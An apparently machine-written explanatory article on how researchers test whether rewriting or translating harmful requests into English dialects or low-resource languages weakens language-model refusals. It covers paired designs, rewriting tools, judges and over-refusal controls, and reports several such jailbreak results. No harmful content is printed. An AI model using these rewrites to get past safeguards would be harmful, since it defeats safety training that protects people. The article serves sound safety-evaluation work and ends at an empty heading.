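# Harmful compliance when harmful requests are rewritten in English dialects

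## What a dialect rewrite experiment measures

A dialect rewrite experiment starts with requests a language model should refuse, such as for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers rewrite each request in another dialect of English, keeping the meaning as close as they can, and send both versions to the same model. If the model helps more often with the dialect versions, its safeguards depend partly on how a person writes.

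Those safeguards come largely from refusal training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which does not specifically train it to refuse requests. Developers then train it on example conversations, and after that on feedback that rewards it for declining harmful requests and answering ordinary ones. The model has to generalise from those examples to wordings they did not cover. Research on LLM safety concentrates heavily on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications and found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so they are unlikely to have specified a dialect. The dialect is usually Standard American English (SAE), the edited variety used as the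 baseline below.

### Four varieties of English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English used mainly by Black Americans, with its own grammatical rules. Speakers can drop "is", as in "She at the library". They can also use "be" to mark a habit. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, give the example "He be working", which means that he works regularly, whether or not he is working now. "He be working right now" breaks this rule, and a careless rewrite can easily produce sentences that don't belong to any dialect.

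Indian English often uses the "-ing" form where SAE does not ("I am knowing the answer") and turns a statement into a question with a fixed tag ("You are coming tomorrow, isn't it?"). In Nigerian English "off" can be a verb, as in "Please off the light", and "next tomorrow" means the day after tomorrow. Speakers of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, add particles such as "lah" to reassure or insist ("Can lah" means roughly "Sure, no problem"). They also mark a finished action with "already" ("He eat already"). Speakers differ in how many of these features they use, and many Nigerians, Indians and Singaporeans write formal English that an American reader would find unremarkable.

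People sometimes confuse dialect with creoles, slang, misspellings and accent. Nigerian Pidgin is a creole, a language with its own grammar and a largely English vocabulary. "I dey cook rice" is Pidgin for "I am cooking rice", and a result for Pidgin is not a result for Nigerian English. The distinction between dialect and creole is not always sharp, since some linguists class Singlish as a creole too. Slang is a matter of vocabulary, and a slang sentence such as "That film slaps" can have standard grammar. A misspelling such as "teh" doesn't follow the rules of any variety. Accent is a feature of speech and appears in writing only when a writer respells words, as in "dat" for "that". Zhou and colleagues left such respellings, which an earlier conversion tool had relied on, out of their AAE rewrites because they wanted AAE as people write it. If a rewrite drops "is", adds slang and respells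 half the words, any of those edits could have caused a change in the model's behaviour.

### The same request twice

A paired design changes only the variety of English. The underlying request, the model, its settings, any standing instructions from the developer, and the judge (the person, program or second model that labels each response) stay the same. Pairing matters because models refuse some requests and comply with others almost regardless of wording. A study that sent one batch of requests in SAE and a different batch in Singlish could find a difference because the model was more likely to refuse one batch in any dialect.

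*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compared languages instead of dialects, but its design applies directly to dialects. It paired 100 harmful English prompts with Somali translations verified by a native speaker, then gave both sets to four small open-weight models (whose files anyone can download), using identical settings and one judge.

Paired prompts can also differ in more than language. In *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), the English prompts are blunt questions about killing or poisoning, while the Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala versions wrap the same aim in role play, history or folklore. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the English prompts but only 35% to 55% of those in the other languages, with 14 prompts per language. But Faruna also reports that this kind of framing raises compliance in English. The study also detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot",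 so it could count a polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Because language, framing and the judge's reliability all changed together, the results can't show how much each contributed to the drop. A dialect study runs the same risk if the rewriting tool also makes requests vaguer, friendlier or less explicit.

### Refusal, deflection and compliance

A refusal declines the request. A compliant response gives substantial help with it. Deflection covers the rest, often replies in which the model misread the question, wandered off or produced nonsense. If R, D and C are the shares of responses of each kind, then

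R + D + C = 1

A fall of 20 points in R means that D and C together rose by 20 points. It leaves open how the 20 points divide, and a study that reports only refusals has not measured harmful help at all. Dahir's counts, out of 100 prompts per language, show how far apart the two can be. (The label "unclear" in that study corresponds to deflection.)

| Model | Refused, English → Somali | Unclear, English → Somali | Complied, English → Somali | Change in compliance |
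|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 7 | 0 → 81 | 0 → 12 | +12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 10 | +10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 → 25 | 0 → 71 | 4 → 4 | 0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 → 5 | 0 → 91 | 17 → 4 | −13 |

Aya-23-8B refused far less often in Somali than in English, but it also gave harmful help less often, because 91 of its 100 Somali replies were unusable. Gemma-2-9B had the smallest drop in refusals but still showed a real rise in compliance. The compliance counts also overstate how much harmful help the models gave, since only nine of the 30 Somali responses counted as compliant were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma.

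Dahir then tested models on 50 harmless prompts in Somali, a control that dialect studies also need. Qwen-2.5-7B gave no helpful answers, and Gemma-2-9B answered 32% of the prompts helpfully. Aya-23-8B refused 34%, and refusing harmless requests like these is called over-refusal. Without this control, a model that refuses every request in an unfamiliar language or dialect would look safe.

Deflection is common in larger studies too. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, audited non-harmful replies from four smaller models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5% the model either cited trouble with the language or produced something generic, confused or incoherent. (Their term "language deflection" covers only the first kind of failure; here both count as deflection.)

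A model's weak command of a language can also make its compliant responses less harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports this for long role-play prompts. Among Llama-3.1-8B's responses that were not refusals, the average harmfulness score was 73 out of 100 in English and 51 in other languages. Part of that difference may be an artefact of a fixed length limit, which cut off more of the non-English answers. The paper interprets the lower scores as a sign that the models followed the role play less competently, which is not evidence of safer behaviour.

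Developers often report the complement of the compliance rate. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm (R + D, or 1 − C, in the terms used here). The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt, pooled over seven languages, including English. The report lists no English dialects, so we cannot tell from this figure whether Nigerian or Singaporean users would get the same treatment as Americans.

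### The dialect gap and its margin of error

The quantity of interest is the dialect gap:

G = C(dialect) − C(standard)

A positive G means that rewriting requests in dialect increased harmful help. A G near zero means that the rewriting made little difference to harmful help, even if refusals changed.

In an invented study of 400 pairs, the model complies with only the dialect version in 36 pairs, only the standard version in 16, both in 24, and neither in 324. Compliance is then 60 out of 400 in dialect (15%) and 40 out of 400 in SAE (10%), so G is 5 percentage points. The 348 pairs with matching outcomes add nothing to the difference, so G equals (36 − 16)/400.

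The same 52 mismatched pairs supply most of the uncertainty. With b pairs going one way, c the other way, and n pairs in all, the usual large-sample standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to √51/400 here, or about 1.8 points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Had the study ignored the pairing and treated its two sets of responses as unrelated samples, the interval would have run from about 0.4 to 9.6. Dahir's significance test, McNemar's, uses only the mismatched pairs as well. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 16 if each mismatched pair were a coin toss, which is below 1%.

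If the study had only 50 pairs in the same proportions, the expected counts would be 4.5 and 2. G would still be 5 points, but the interval would run from about −5 to 15. A study of this size could miss an increase in harmful compliance from 5% to 15%, or report a gap where none exists. A finding of "no significant difference" on 50 prompts is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of requests. It doesn't include error from bad rewrites or from the judge, and judge error could easily exceed 5 points if the judge misreads dialect.

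### Two opposed expectations

Safety training may fail on forms of language that it rarely included, which would produce a positive gap. This idea goes back to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), which tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The study used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench test set into twelve languages, and had people label the model's replies. GPT-4 gave harmful help in 1% of cases in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic.

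The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that got through in at least one of four low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training), so it describes an attacker who can try each language in turn. Deflection also affects the results. GPT-4 refused under 5% of the Hmong prompts, compared with 17% of the Zulu ones, yet it gave harmful help in only 29% of Hmong cases because two thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear. Yong and colleagues attributed the Zulu result to the model's abilities having spread to languages that its safety training had not reached. They acknowledged that they had shown how the safeguards fail but not why.

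Later models narrowed this gap, though unevenly. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on AdvBench in ten languages. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers less than 2% of the time in every language, including Swahili and Telugu. The small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B did so 2% of the time in English and 52% in Bengali. The study did not include Zulu or Hmong, so its results are only loosely comparable with those from 2023. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies, tested two mid-sized open-weight models in ten languages and found safety levels within roughly 10–15% of English.

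A gap that is small in plain chat may be larger in another setting. Atil and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4 equally safe in Chinese and English. Nawal and colleagues let models fetch a web page that directly assisted the harmful request. When Claude Sonnet 4 fetched the page, it gave harmful answers in 21% of the English cases and 49% of the Chinese ones.

One might instead expect a model that understands a dialect to recognise harm just as well as it does in SAE, which would put G close to zero. The 2023 test offers some support, since GPT-4 was as safe in Italian, a widely used language, as in English. An English dialect shares most of its vocabulary with SAE, including the words that usually show that a request is harmful, so it should resemble Italian more than Zulu. Only direct experiments can test whether this analogy holds.

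A model may also recognise a harmful prompt and still not refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three open-weight models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts across ten high-resource languages and 43.9% across six low-resource ones. The researchers computed a "harmfulness direction", the average difference between the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages. Scores along that direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, in most cases well. But harmful prompts scored lower there than in the high-resource languages, and fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the models refused many harmful prompts that they had not refused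 before.

If AAE or Singlish weakened the refusal signal in the same way, a model could understand a request, detect that it is harmful, and still comply. Researchers have not settled how far such findings extend across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that earlier evidence for a shared refusal signal came from 14 languages, of which only Yoruba was truly low-resource.

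Older models, at least, may also not fully understand dialect. When Zhou and colleagues converted ordinary exam questions from SAE into AAE, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on humanities questions fell from 80.4% to 68.7%. Some of that drop may come from the conversion, since translating the questions back preserved the meaning in only 93.7% of cases. A similar loss of comprehension on harmful requests could show up as deflection, with R falling and C unchanged.

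## How harmful requests are rewritten into dialect

To measure a dialect gap, researchers need hundreds of requests with the same meaning in two varieties of English. They can produce the dialect versions by using software that applies grammar rules, using a language model, or paying speakers of the dialect. Most of the tools come from research on question answering and reasoning. Their developers tested them mostly on harmless text, so a tool that rewrites exam questions well may still distort a request for help with fraud.

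### Grammar rules for AAE

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned linguists' descriptions of AAE into software. The program first labels the part of speech of each word in a standard English sentence and works out how the words depend on one another. It then applies rules for eleven features of AAE. Four of those rules would change a harmless sentence as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | Result |
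|---|---|---|
| (Original) | | My sister's friend doesn't have a car, so she is usually late. |
| Drop the possessive ending | A possessive "'s" | My sister friend doesn't have a car, so she is usually late. |
| Negative concord (two negatives for one negation) | A negated verb with an indefinite object | My sister friend doesn't have no car, so she is usually late. |
| Use one verb form for all persons | A third-person verb form | My sister friend don't have no car, so she is usually late. |
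| Drop "is" or "are" | A present-tense "is" or "are" | My sister friend don't have no car, so she usually late. |

The triggers keep a rule from applying everywhere. "She doesn't have the keys" would not gain a second negative, because "the keys" is definite.

A speaker describing a habit might well write "she be late". VALUE has no rule for this habitual "be", and one would be hard to write because "she is late" can describe one morning or a pattern of behaviour, with the same parse either way. A word like "usually" can show which is meant, but many sentences contain no such clue. Multi-VALUE, the successor to VALUE, omits some features of tense and aspect because standard English grammar doesn't always mark the distinction.

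VALUE also swaps words, using a dictionary of 1,988 word pairs that Ziems and colleagues built from public tweets. It replaces any listed word with a randomly chosen AAE counterpart. For a safety test, this step is riskier than the grammar rules. Some entries are respellings ("wit" for "with") and others are slang. "Money" can become "paper", so a request about counterfeiting money could turn into one about counterfeiting paper. The replacements for "dude" include forms of a racial slur. One of the grammar rules also inserts the word "ass", which a model may treat as an obscenity even though it has a regular grammatical role in AAE. Edits like these could make a model refuse more often for reasons unrelated to dialect grammar.

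The researchers had AAE speakers in Atlanta check the grammar rules. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted between 91.4% and 97.9% of the edits, while all three accepted between 57.9% and 85.3%. Agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Typical mistakes came from applying a rule too widely, such as removing the possessive from the brand name Reese's Pieces.

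These acceptance rates cover only part of what the program does. The speakers saw only the grammar edits and never rated the dictionary's output. The researchers also left the "ass" constructions out of the check because the speakers found them sensitive. When the speakers objected to offensive sentences in the source material, including mentions of sexual violence, the researchers removed such sentences with automatic classifiers, so the check provides the least evidence about the kind of text that a safety test would use.

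### Multi-VALUE and the eWAVE atlas

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, extended the approach to 50 dialects and 189 features. They relied on the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which more than 80 linguists recorded 235 grammatical features and rated how widespread each one is in over 70 varieties. The program handles each feature in four steps:

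1. It parses the sentence.
2. It checks whether the sentence contains the pattern that the rule changes.
3. If so, it decides at random whether to make the edit. The chance is 100% for a feature that eWAVE rates as pervasive or obligatory in the dialect, 60% for one that is neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for a rare one, and zero for one that is absent or undocumented.
4. It makes the edit and passes the new sentence to the next rule.

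Singlish, for example, has a passive built with "give". The rule applies to passive verbs with a named agent and rewrites the sentence as the subject, "give", the agent and the plain verb, so "The cake was eaten by the dog" becomes "The cake give the dog eat." The program always applies this rule in Singlish, where eWAVE rates the feature as pervasive or obligatory. In Philippine English, where the feature is rare, the program applies it with a 30% chance.

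Because of the random step, the same request can be rewritten in several ways. Suppose a request matches three rules once each, and each rule has a 60% chance of being applied. All three edits then appear in about 22% of rewrites, and none in about 6%. A study that generates one rewrite per request tests only one of these possible versions. But researchers can switch each rule on or off, so they can study features one at a time, which is hard with the other methods.

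Coverage and checking differ a good deal among the varieties that matter here.

| Variety | Features with a rule | Share of its eWAVE features | Speakers among the 72 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban AAE | 118 | 83.7% | 1 |
| Indian English | 90 | 90.0% | 11 |
| Singlish | 67 | 89.3% | 0 |
| Nigerian English | 45 | 88.2% | 0 |

The annotators judged about 19,000 sentence pairs in their own dialects. Ziems and colleagues report scores for 92 rules but not for the other 97. By majority vote, 74 of the 92 were right more than 95% of the time, and all were right at least 81% of the time. No speaker of Nigerian English or Singlish took part, so any approval of the rules used for those varieties comes from speakers of other dialects with the same features.

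Multi-VALUE also omits whole parts of a dialect. It does not cover vocabulary, so it would not produce the Nigerian phrase "next tomorrow". Its only two discourse rules insert the word "like", so its Singlish contains no "lah". The developers also excluded creoles, which rules out Nigerian Pidgin. A harmful request rewritten by Multi-VALUE keeps most of its original nouns and verbs, including the words that make it recognisably harmful. This is an advantage for a controlled experiment, but a Singaporean reader might not recognise the result as Singlish.

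The program also edits some dialects more than others. When Ziems and colleagues ran 7,983 reading-comprehension questions through it, it changed 85.4% of them for Indian English but only 21.6% for Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican American communities. Requests that the program leaves unchanged can't contribute to a dialect gap. If it changed 21.6% of a set of harmful requests, and harmful compliance rose by 10 points among those, the gap over the full set would be about 2 points. A larger gap for Indian than for Chicano English could therefore reflect heavier editing.

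### Rewriting with a language model

For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues also tried a neural rewriting system based on GPT-2. Its output was more varied than that of the rules, but it sometimes invented details or deleted important ones. Much larger models have since made neural rewriting more practical, but they still sometimes make these errors.

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave language models explicit instructions based on the eWAVE dialect atlas. For each feature that the atlas gives its highest rating in a dialect, GPT-4 wrote a guideline with two steps. The qualification step determines whether the feature can apply to a sentence, and the application step specifies the edit. For dialects that use "she" for objects, for example, the qualification step is to find an object and a pronoun that refers to it, and the application step is to replace the pronoun.

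A second model, Gemma-2-27B, works through the dialect's features in random order. After each edit, a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares the new sentence with the original, and the pipeline discards the edit if this checker finds a change in meaning. Lee and colleagues produced 38 varieties this way. Twenty imitate learners of English with different first languages, using features drawn from learner essays and a catalogue of learner grammar. The other 18 are dialects, including AAE but not Indian, Nigerian or Singaporean English.

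Three annotators reviewed 150 outputs, 25 from each of six candidate rewriting models. They found that 149 followed the guideline, 133 kept the meaning, and 132 did both. Most failures came from the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 25 outputs from Gemma-2-27B, which Lee and colleagues used for the datasets, 23 passed. The annotators had strong academic English, but Lee and colleagues do not describe them as speakers of the dialects and did not ask them whether the sentences sounded natural.

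In a larger check, human annotators found a change of meaning in roughly one in six of the sentences that the automatic meaning checker had accepted (83.6% precision). The checker rarely rejected a good rewrite (97.0% recall). Wrongly accepting one sentence in six may be tolerable for exam questions, but it is a high error rate for a safety test because the dialect gap may be only a few points.

The effect of converting a benchmark into dialect can depend heavily on the test material. On a set of science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.5% in the original English and 96.8% in AAE, so it evidently understood most of the rewrites. On WinoGrande, puzzles about which of two nouns a sentence refers to, its score fell from 91.1% to 81.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks are more sensitive to dialect. But these puzzles depend on small cues in the wording, so some of the drop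 may come from edits that damaged the puzzles.

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used a shorter procedure. According to *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples based on eWAVE and had it translate the rest. They then discarded translations that overlapped too closely with the original and compared the remainder with Multi-VALUE's output. The filter removes unchanged questions, but it also skews the test set towards text that GPT-4o altered heavily, which is probably the most likely to have lost some of its meaning.

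A model can draw on context, vocabulary and idiom that no rule covers, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Oh and colleagues traced one mistake to a guideline a language model had written for Trans-EnV. The guideline was meant to replace the simple past with the present perfect, and its example turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum." This dropped "yesterday", so the rewriting model learned to delete expressions of time.

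Oh and colleagues also ran one passage of travel advice through both earlier systems. The original recommended restaurants with full car parks as a sign "that locals eat there regularly". Multi-VALUE's version dropped the word "locals" and many prepositions, leaving "a good sign that eats there regularly". Trans-EnV's version added advice to avoid places with empty car parks. In a harmful request, dropped words could remove the target or the method, and an added detail could make the request sound better or worse.

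The rewriting model may also refuse to rewrite a harmful request or may tone it down, because it has usually had safety training. None of the evaluations above measured either problem, because none of them used a set of harmful requests.

### Rewriting by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) hired AAE speakers to rewrite reasoning questions for ReDial, the test set in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. Speakers can choose wording that fits the situation and leave out features that would be grammatical but odd. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that manual rewriting can produce high-quality text, but point to the cost of recruiting qualified people for every new dialect and dataset. Rewriting harmful requests by hand also burdens people with composing messages about violence or abuse.

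A cheaper option is to have speakers correct the software's output. For VALUE's speaker-checked test sets, AAE speakers confirmed each rewrite or replaced it with their own translation. They approved 2,932 rewrites and replaced 2,696 in a set of paired questions from Quora, which look more like chatbot requests than news or film reviews do. They replaced nearly half even though, in the earlier check, a majority had accepted more than nine in ten individual edits.

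Multi-VALUE shows the same contrast. Its developers asked speakers of Chicano and Indian English to check every question that the program had changed. The speakers found the rewrite fully acceptable for 82.7% of the Chicano English questions but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the larger number of edits in each Indian English question. If every edit were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, a sentence with eight edits would be correct only 66% of the time. A program can therefore score well on each rule and still produce many faulty sentences.

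After the speakers had rephrased or removed the errors, 1,498 changed questions remained in Chicano English and 5,289 in Indian English. Ziems and colleagues compared the raw and corrected versions using BERT, an early language model. BERT scored 77.2 on the SAE questions, 70.8 on the raw Indian English questions and 72.3 on the corrected ones. Correcting the questions therefore removed nearly a quarter of the apparent drop. The researchers suspect that the program used more dialect features than some speakers would. Nobody has shown that raw rewrites also exaggerate a gap in harmful compliance, let alone to the same degree.

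In corrected sets, a speaker who starts from the program's sentence may approve something acceptable that they would never have written. Even a good translation of an SAE request keeps the original's content and order, whereas a person asking for help in their own words might phrase the whole request differently.

### Does eWAVE describe how users write?

Multi-VALUE, Trans-EnV and EnDive all depend on the eWAVE atlas, so errors in it affect all three. Oh and colleagues tested eWAVE while building DialectLLM, a tool they first called MDial. DialectLLM covers nine national varieties, including Indian and Nigerian English but not AAE or Singlish. It alters vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar, and it uses language models to apply changes that native linguists or speakers have approved.

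The annotators rated how common each grammatical feature is in their country, on a four-point scale, and said whether a model should use it in its own replies. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of eWAVE's features for model replies. A feature rejected for model replies can still be authentic in a user's message. For example, all of the annotators rated the filler "like" as common in speech but said that a model should not use it. The 90% figure is therefore not a reason to reject tests of harmful requests in dialect, because these tests put the dialect in the user's message.

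The annotators' ratings are a more relevant warning for users. They matched eWAVE's ratings for only 34% of features on average, with 18% for Indian English and 41% for Nigerian English. Some mismatches may be differences of degree rather than rejections, such as when an annotator rated a feature as occasional and eWAVE calls it pervasive. But even that difference affects the text, because it lowers the chance of an edit in Multi-VALUE from 100% to 60%. The comparison also can't show which features eWAVE has missed, because the annotators did not review those that it lists as absent from their dialect.

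With only three annotators for each of these two varieties, some of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement. Across the five dialects with three annotators each, all three agreed on whether a feature existed in 82.1% of cases. The atlas, eWAVE, is also likely to differ from what people type. Oh and colleagues found that some of its patterns are out of date. Multi-VALUE's developers warn that it is ultimately based on oral interviews, in which linguists chose the spelling, and that how often speakers use a feature varies with the setting.

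Oh and colleagues then had native speakers of six dialects compare DialectLLM's text with Trans-EnV's. The speakers preferred DialectLLM in about 99% of cases, for both user messages and model replies. In one Irish example, Trans-EnV wrote "Thou have any tips", which the Irish annotators considered archaic. This is strong evidence that applying eWAVE's features directly produces awkward text, but weaker evidence that DialectLLM's text is natural, because the speakers were told to pick the less bad version if both were bad.

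### How a faulty rewrite can create a gap

A rewrite can change a model's behaviour for reasons other than the dialect itself. It may be unnatural, ask for something else, or make the request seem less harmful.

Unnatural text is the easiest of these to spot. In one example from Multi-VALUE's instructions to annotators, "What was it called?" becomes "What-all have been it called?" If a model complied more often with requests in this form, the cause might be unusual grammar in general. Researchers could test this by adding a third version of each request, with a similar number of grammatical errors that belong to no dialect. If the errors raised compliance as much as the dialect features did, researchers could conclude little about dialect speakers, though they would still have found a weakness in the safeguards.

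If rewriting changes a request's meaning, it can widen or narrow the gap in compliance between dialect and SAE. The model may deflect a garbled request. If the request has lost its target or method, the model may give a general answer, as it would to an equally vague request in SAE. Translating the rewrites back into SAE, as Zhou and colleagues did with their exam questions, can catch some of these cases. But the translator may repair a damaged sentence by guessing what it originally said, so a good back-translation doesn't prove that the rewrite kept the original meaning.

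Softening is the most serious problem for a safety test because it can produce the result the researchers are looking for. A rewrite may sound fluent and stay on topic but still replace an explicit word with a vague one, or turn a demand into casual curiosity. In the invented study of 400 pairs described earlier, 20 softened requests (5%) could account for the entire 5-point gap if the model refused the originals and answered the softened versions, and the judge counted those answers as harmful compliance. Most of the error rates for whole rewrites reported above are higher than 5%.

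A good average score for meaning preservation can hide a few requests whose meaning changed, and those may be the ones that changed the model's response. Researchers can check this by showing dialect speakers the pairs in which the model helped with one version and refused the other, and asking whether both versions request the same harmful thing. The speakers should not know which version the model helped with. Researchers can also have the language model that wrote the dialect versions paraphrase each request in Standard American English. If the paraphrases raise compliance as much as the dialect versions do, the likely cause is the rewording rather than the dialect.

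## How dialect misleads judges and moderation filters

The judge in a dialect experiment is usually a classifier or another language model, because labelling thousands of responses by hand is slow. Developers also use classifiers as filters on deployed chatbots, to block messages or replies that score as harmful. If a judge misclassifies text because of its dialect, it distorts the measured gap in harmful compliance between dialect and standard English. The same error in a filter changes what dialect speakers receive from the chatbot.

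### How well judges agree with people

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) checked automatic judges against human labels in *SORRY-Bench*. The benchmark contains 440 harmful requests and 20 rewrites of each, including one in "uncommon dialects". Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 responses from a range of models as fulfilment or refusal. Fulfilment meant harmful compliance, even if the response opened with an apology or a warning. Every other response, including nonsense, counted as refusal, so this category also includes deflection.

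Half of the labelled responses were to rewritten requests, and these could be harder to label. Some models repeated a translated request. Others answered a persuasive rewrite with a bullet list that looked helpful but did not fulfil the request.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of responses on which the judge and the people agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The table multiplies kappa by 100.

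| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 37.3 |
| Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta | 39.0 |
| GPT-4o with written instructions | 78.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 2,640 of the human labels | 81.0 |

People labelled about 70% of the responses as refusals. A judge that guessed at random in the same proportions would agree with them 58% of the time. For a judge that also labels about 70% of responses as refusals, a kappa of 37 corresponds to about 73% raw agreement and a kappa of 81 to about 92%.

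A judge model can also refuse to give a verdict. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to reason step by step before its verdict, its score fell to −50.8. The model often reacted to the harmful request and declined to label it, which the researchers counted as disagreement. If a judge like this reacted differently to AAE and SAE requests, its own safety training would affect the result.

Xie and colleagues do not report these agreement scores separately for dialect. If the labels were spread evenly over the 20 rewrites, only about 176 of the 7,040 would be for dialect requests, so the fine-tuned judge could do much worse on those and still score close to 81 overall.

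The choice of judge matters most when the model's reply is muddled. Keyword matching counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so it can count a muddled reply that deflects a Singlish request as harmful compliance. SORRY-Bench's definition counts the same reply as a refusal. If Singlish causes more deflection than SAE does, keyword matching will show a larger dialect gap than a SORRY-Bench judge would on the same responses.

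### Less accurate judgements of dialect

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested whether model judges rate dialect as accurately as standard text. They produced versions of human-rated statements in 60 varieties of ten language groups, using Multi-VALUE for the ten English dialects. Three small models then rated each statement's toxicity from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). The researchers grouped the scores into three levels, and the table shows, for two of the models, the percentage of ratings that matched the human ones.

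| Variety | Aya-23 | Mistral-NeMo 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| AAE | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Indian English | 57.9 | 58.9 |
| Nigerian English | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Singlish | 59.1 | 58.3 |

All three models did best on standard English. The losses in the table run from 1.4 to 5.2 points, which is modest compared with the models' errors on standard English. Accuracy doesn't show whether the models overrated or underrated toxicity in dialect. Some of the loss may also come from faulty rewrites, since people rated the original statements, not the rewrites.

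Faisal and colleagues conclude that dialect is the weaker area because consistency scores averaged 96.2% across dialects and 99.4% across languages, but they calculated the two scores differently. The dialect score subtracts the average difference in accuracy from 100%, while the language score subtracts the variance, which is much smaller because it is squared. NeMo's language score of 98.75% implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between languages, and its dialect score of 91.75% implies an average difference of 8.25 points between a standard variety and its dialects. Measured in percentage points, NeMo's accuracy varied at least as much between languages as between dialects.

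Larger models also judge dialect differently. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE translations on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the AAE versions more negatively, and most of the differences grew when the models saw both versions together. In that setting, GPT-4o mini gave the AAE tweets an average aggression score of 2.28 out of 5, compared with 1.20 for the SAE tweets.

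Rating a tweet differs from deciding whether a response gives harmful help, but a judge that reads an AAE request as more aggressive might also overestimate the harm in the reply. Researchers can reduce this risk by having the judge score each response separately and by showing it the SAE request in both cases. However, if the rewrite changed the meaning, showing the SAE request makes the judge compare the response with a request that the model never received.

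### How judge error creates or hides a gap

Suppose that a judge catches a share s of the truly compliant responses and wrongly counts a share f of all the others as compliant. If true compliance is C, the judge reports

M = sC + f(1 − C)

If a judge catches the same share s of harmful replies in both varieties of English, and wrongly counts the same share f of harmless replies as harmful, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap G. With s at 90% and f at 2%, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 4.4 points. Equal error rates therefore shrink a real gap, but on average they do not create one.

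Unequal errors can create one. The invented figures below assume 1,000 requests in each variety.

| Case | Truly compliant | Caught by the judge | Wrongly counted | Reported as compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 100 | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| Dialect, with more false alarms | 100 | 90 | 72 | 162 |
| Dialect, with more misses | 150 | 90 | 17 | 107 |

With more false alarms, the judge wrongly counts 8% of the non-compliant dialect responses as compliant, instead of 2%. It then reports a 5.4-point gap even though the model complied equally often in both varieties. With more misses, the judge detects only 60% of the compliant dialect responses and reports almost no gap, even though the model complied 5 points more often in dialect.

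Pooling the SAE responses with either set of dialect responses gives a kappa of about 74, close to GPT-4o's score on SORRY-Bench. A judge can therefore have good overall agreement and still produce a false gap of several points between SAE and dialect responses. False alarms are especially damaging because most responses to harmful requests are refusals, so there are many that the judge can miscount as compliance.

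To find such errors, people need to label a sample of responses in each variety. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, calculated sample sizes for moderation systems with a usual error rate of 10%. With about 200 cases per variety, there is an 80% chance of detecting that one variety has an error rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. Misses and false alarms each need a sample of this size. If a model complies with 10% of requests, researchers would need about 2,000 responses in a dialect to find 200 compliant ones.

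### Disinformation detectors on 50 dialects

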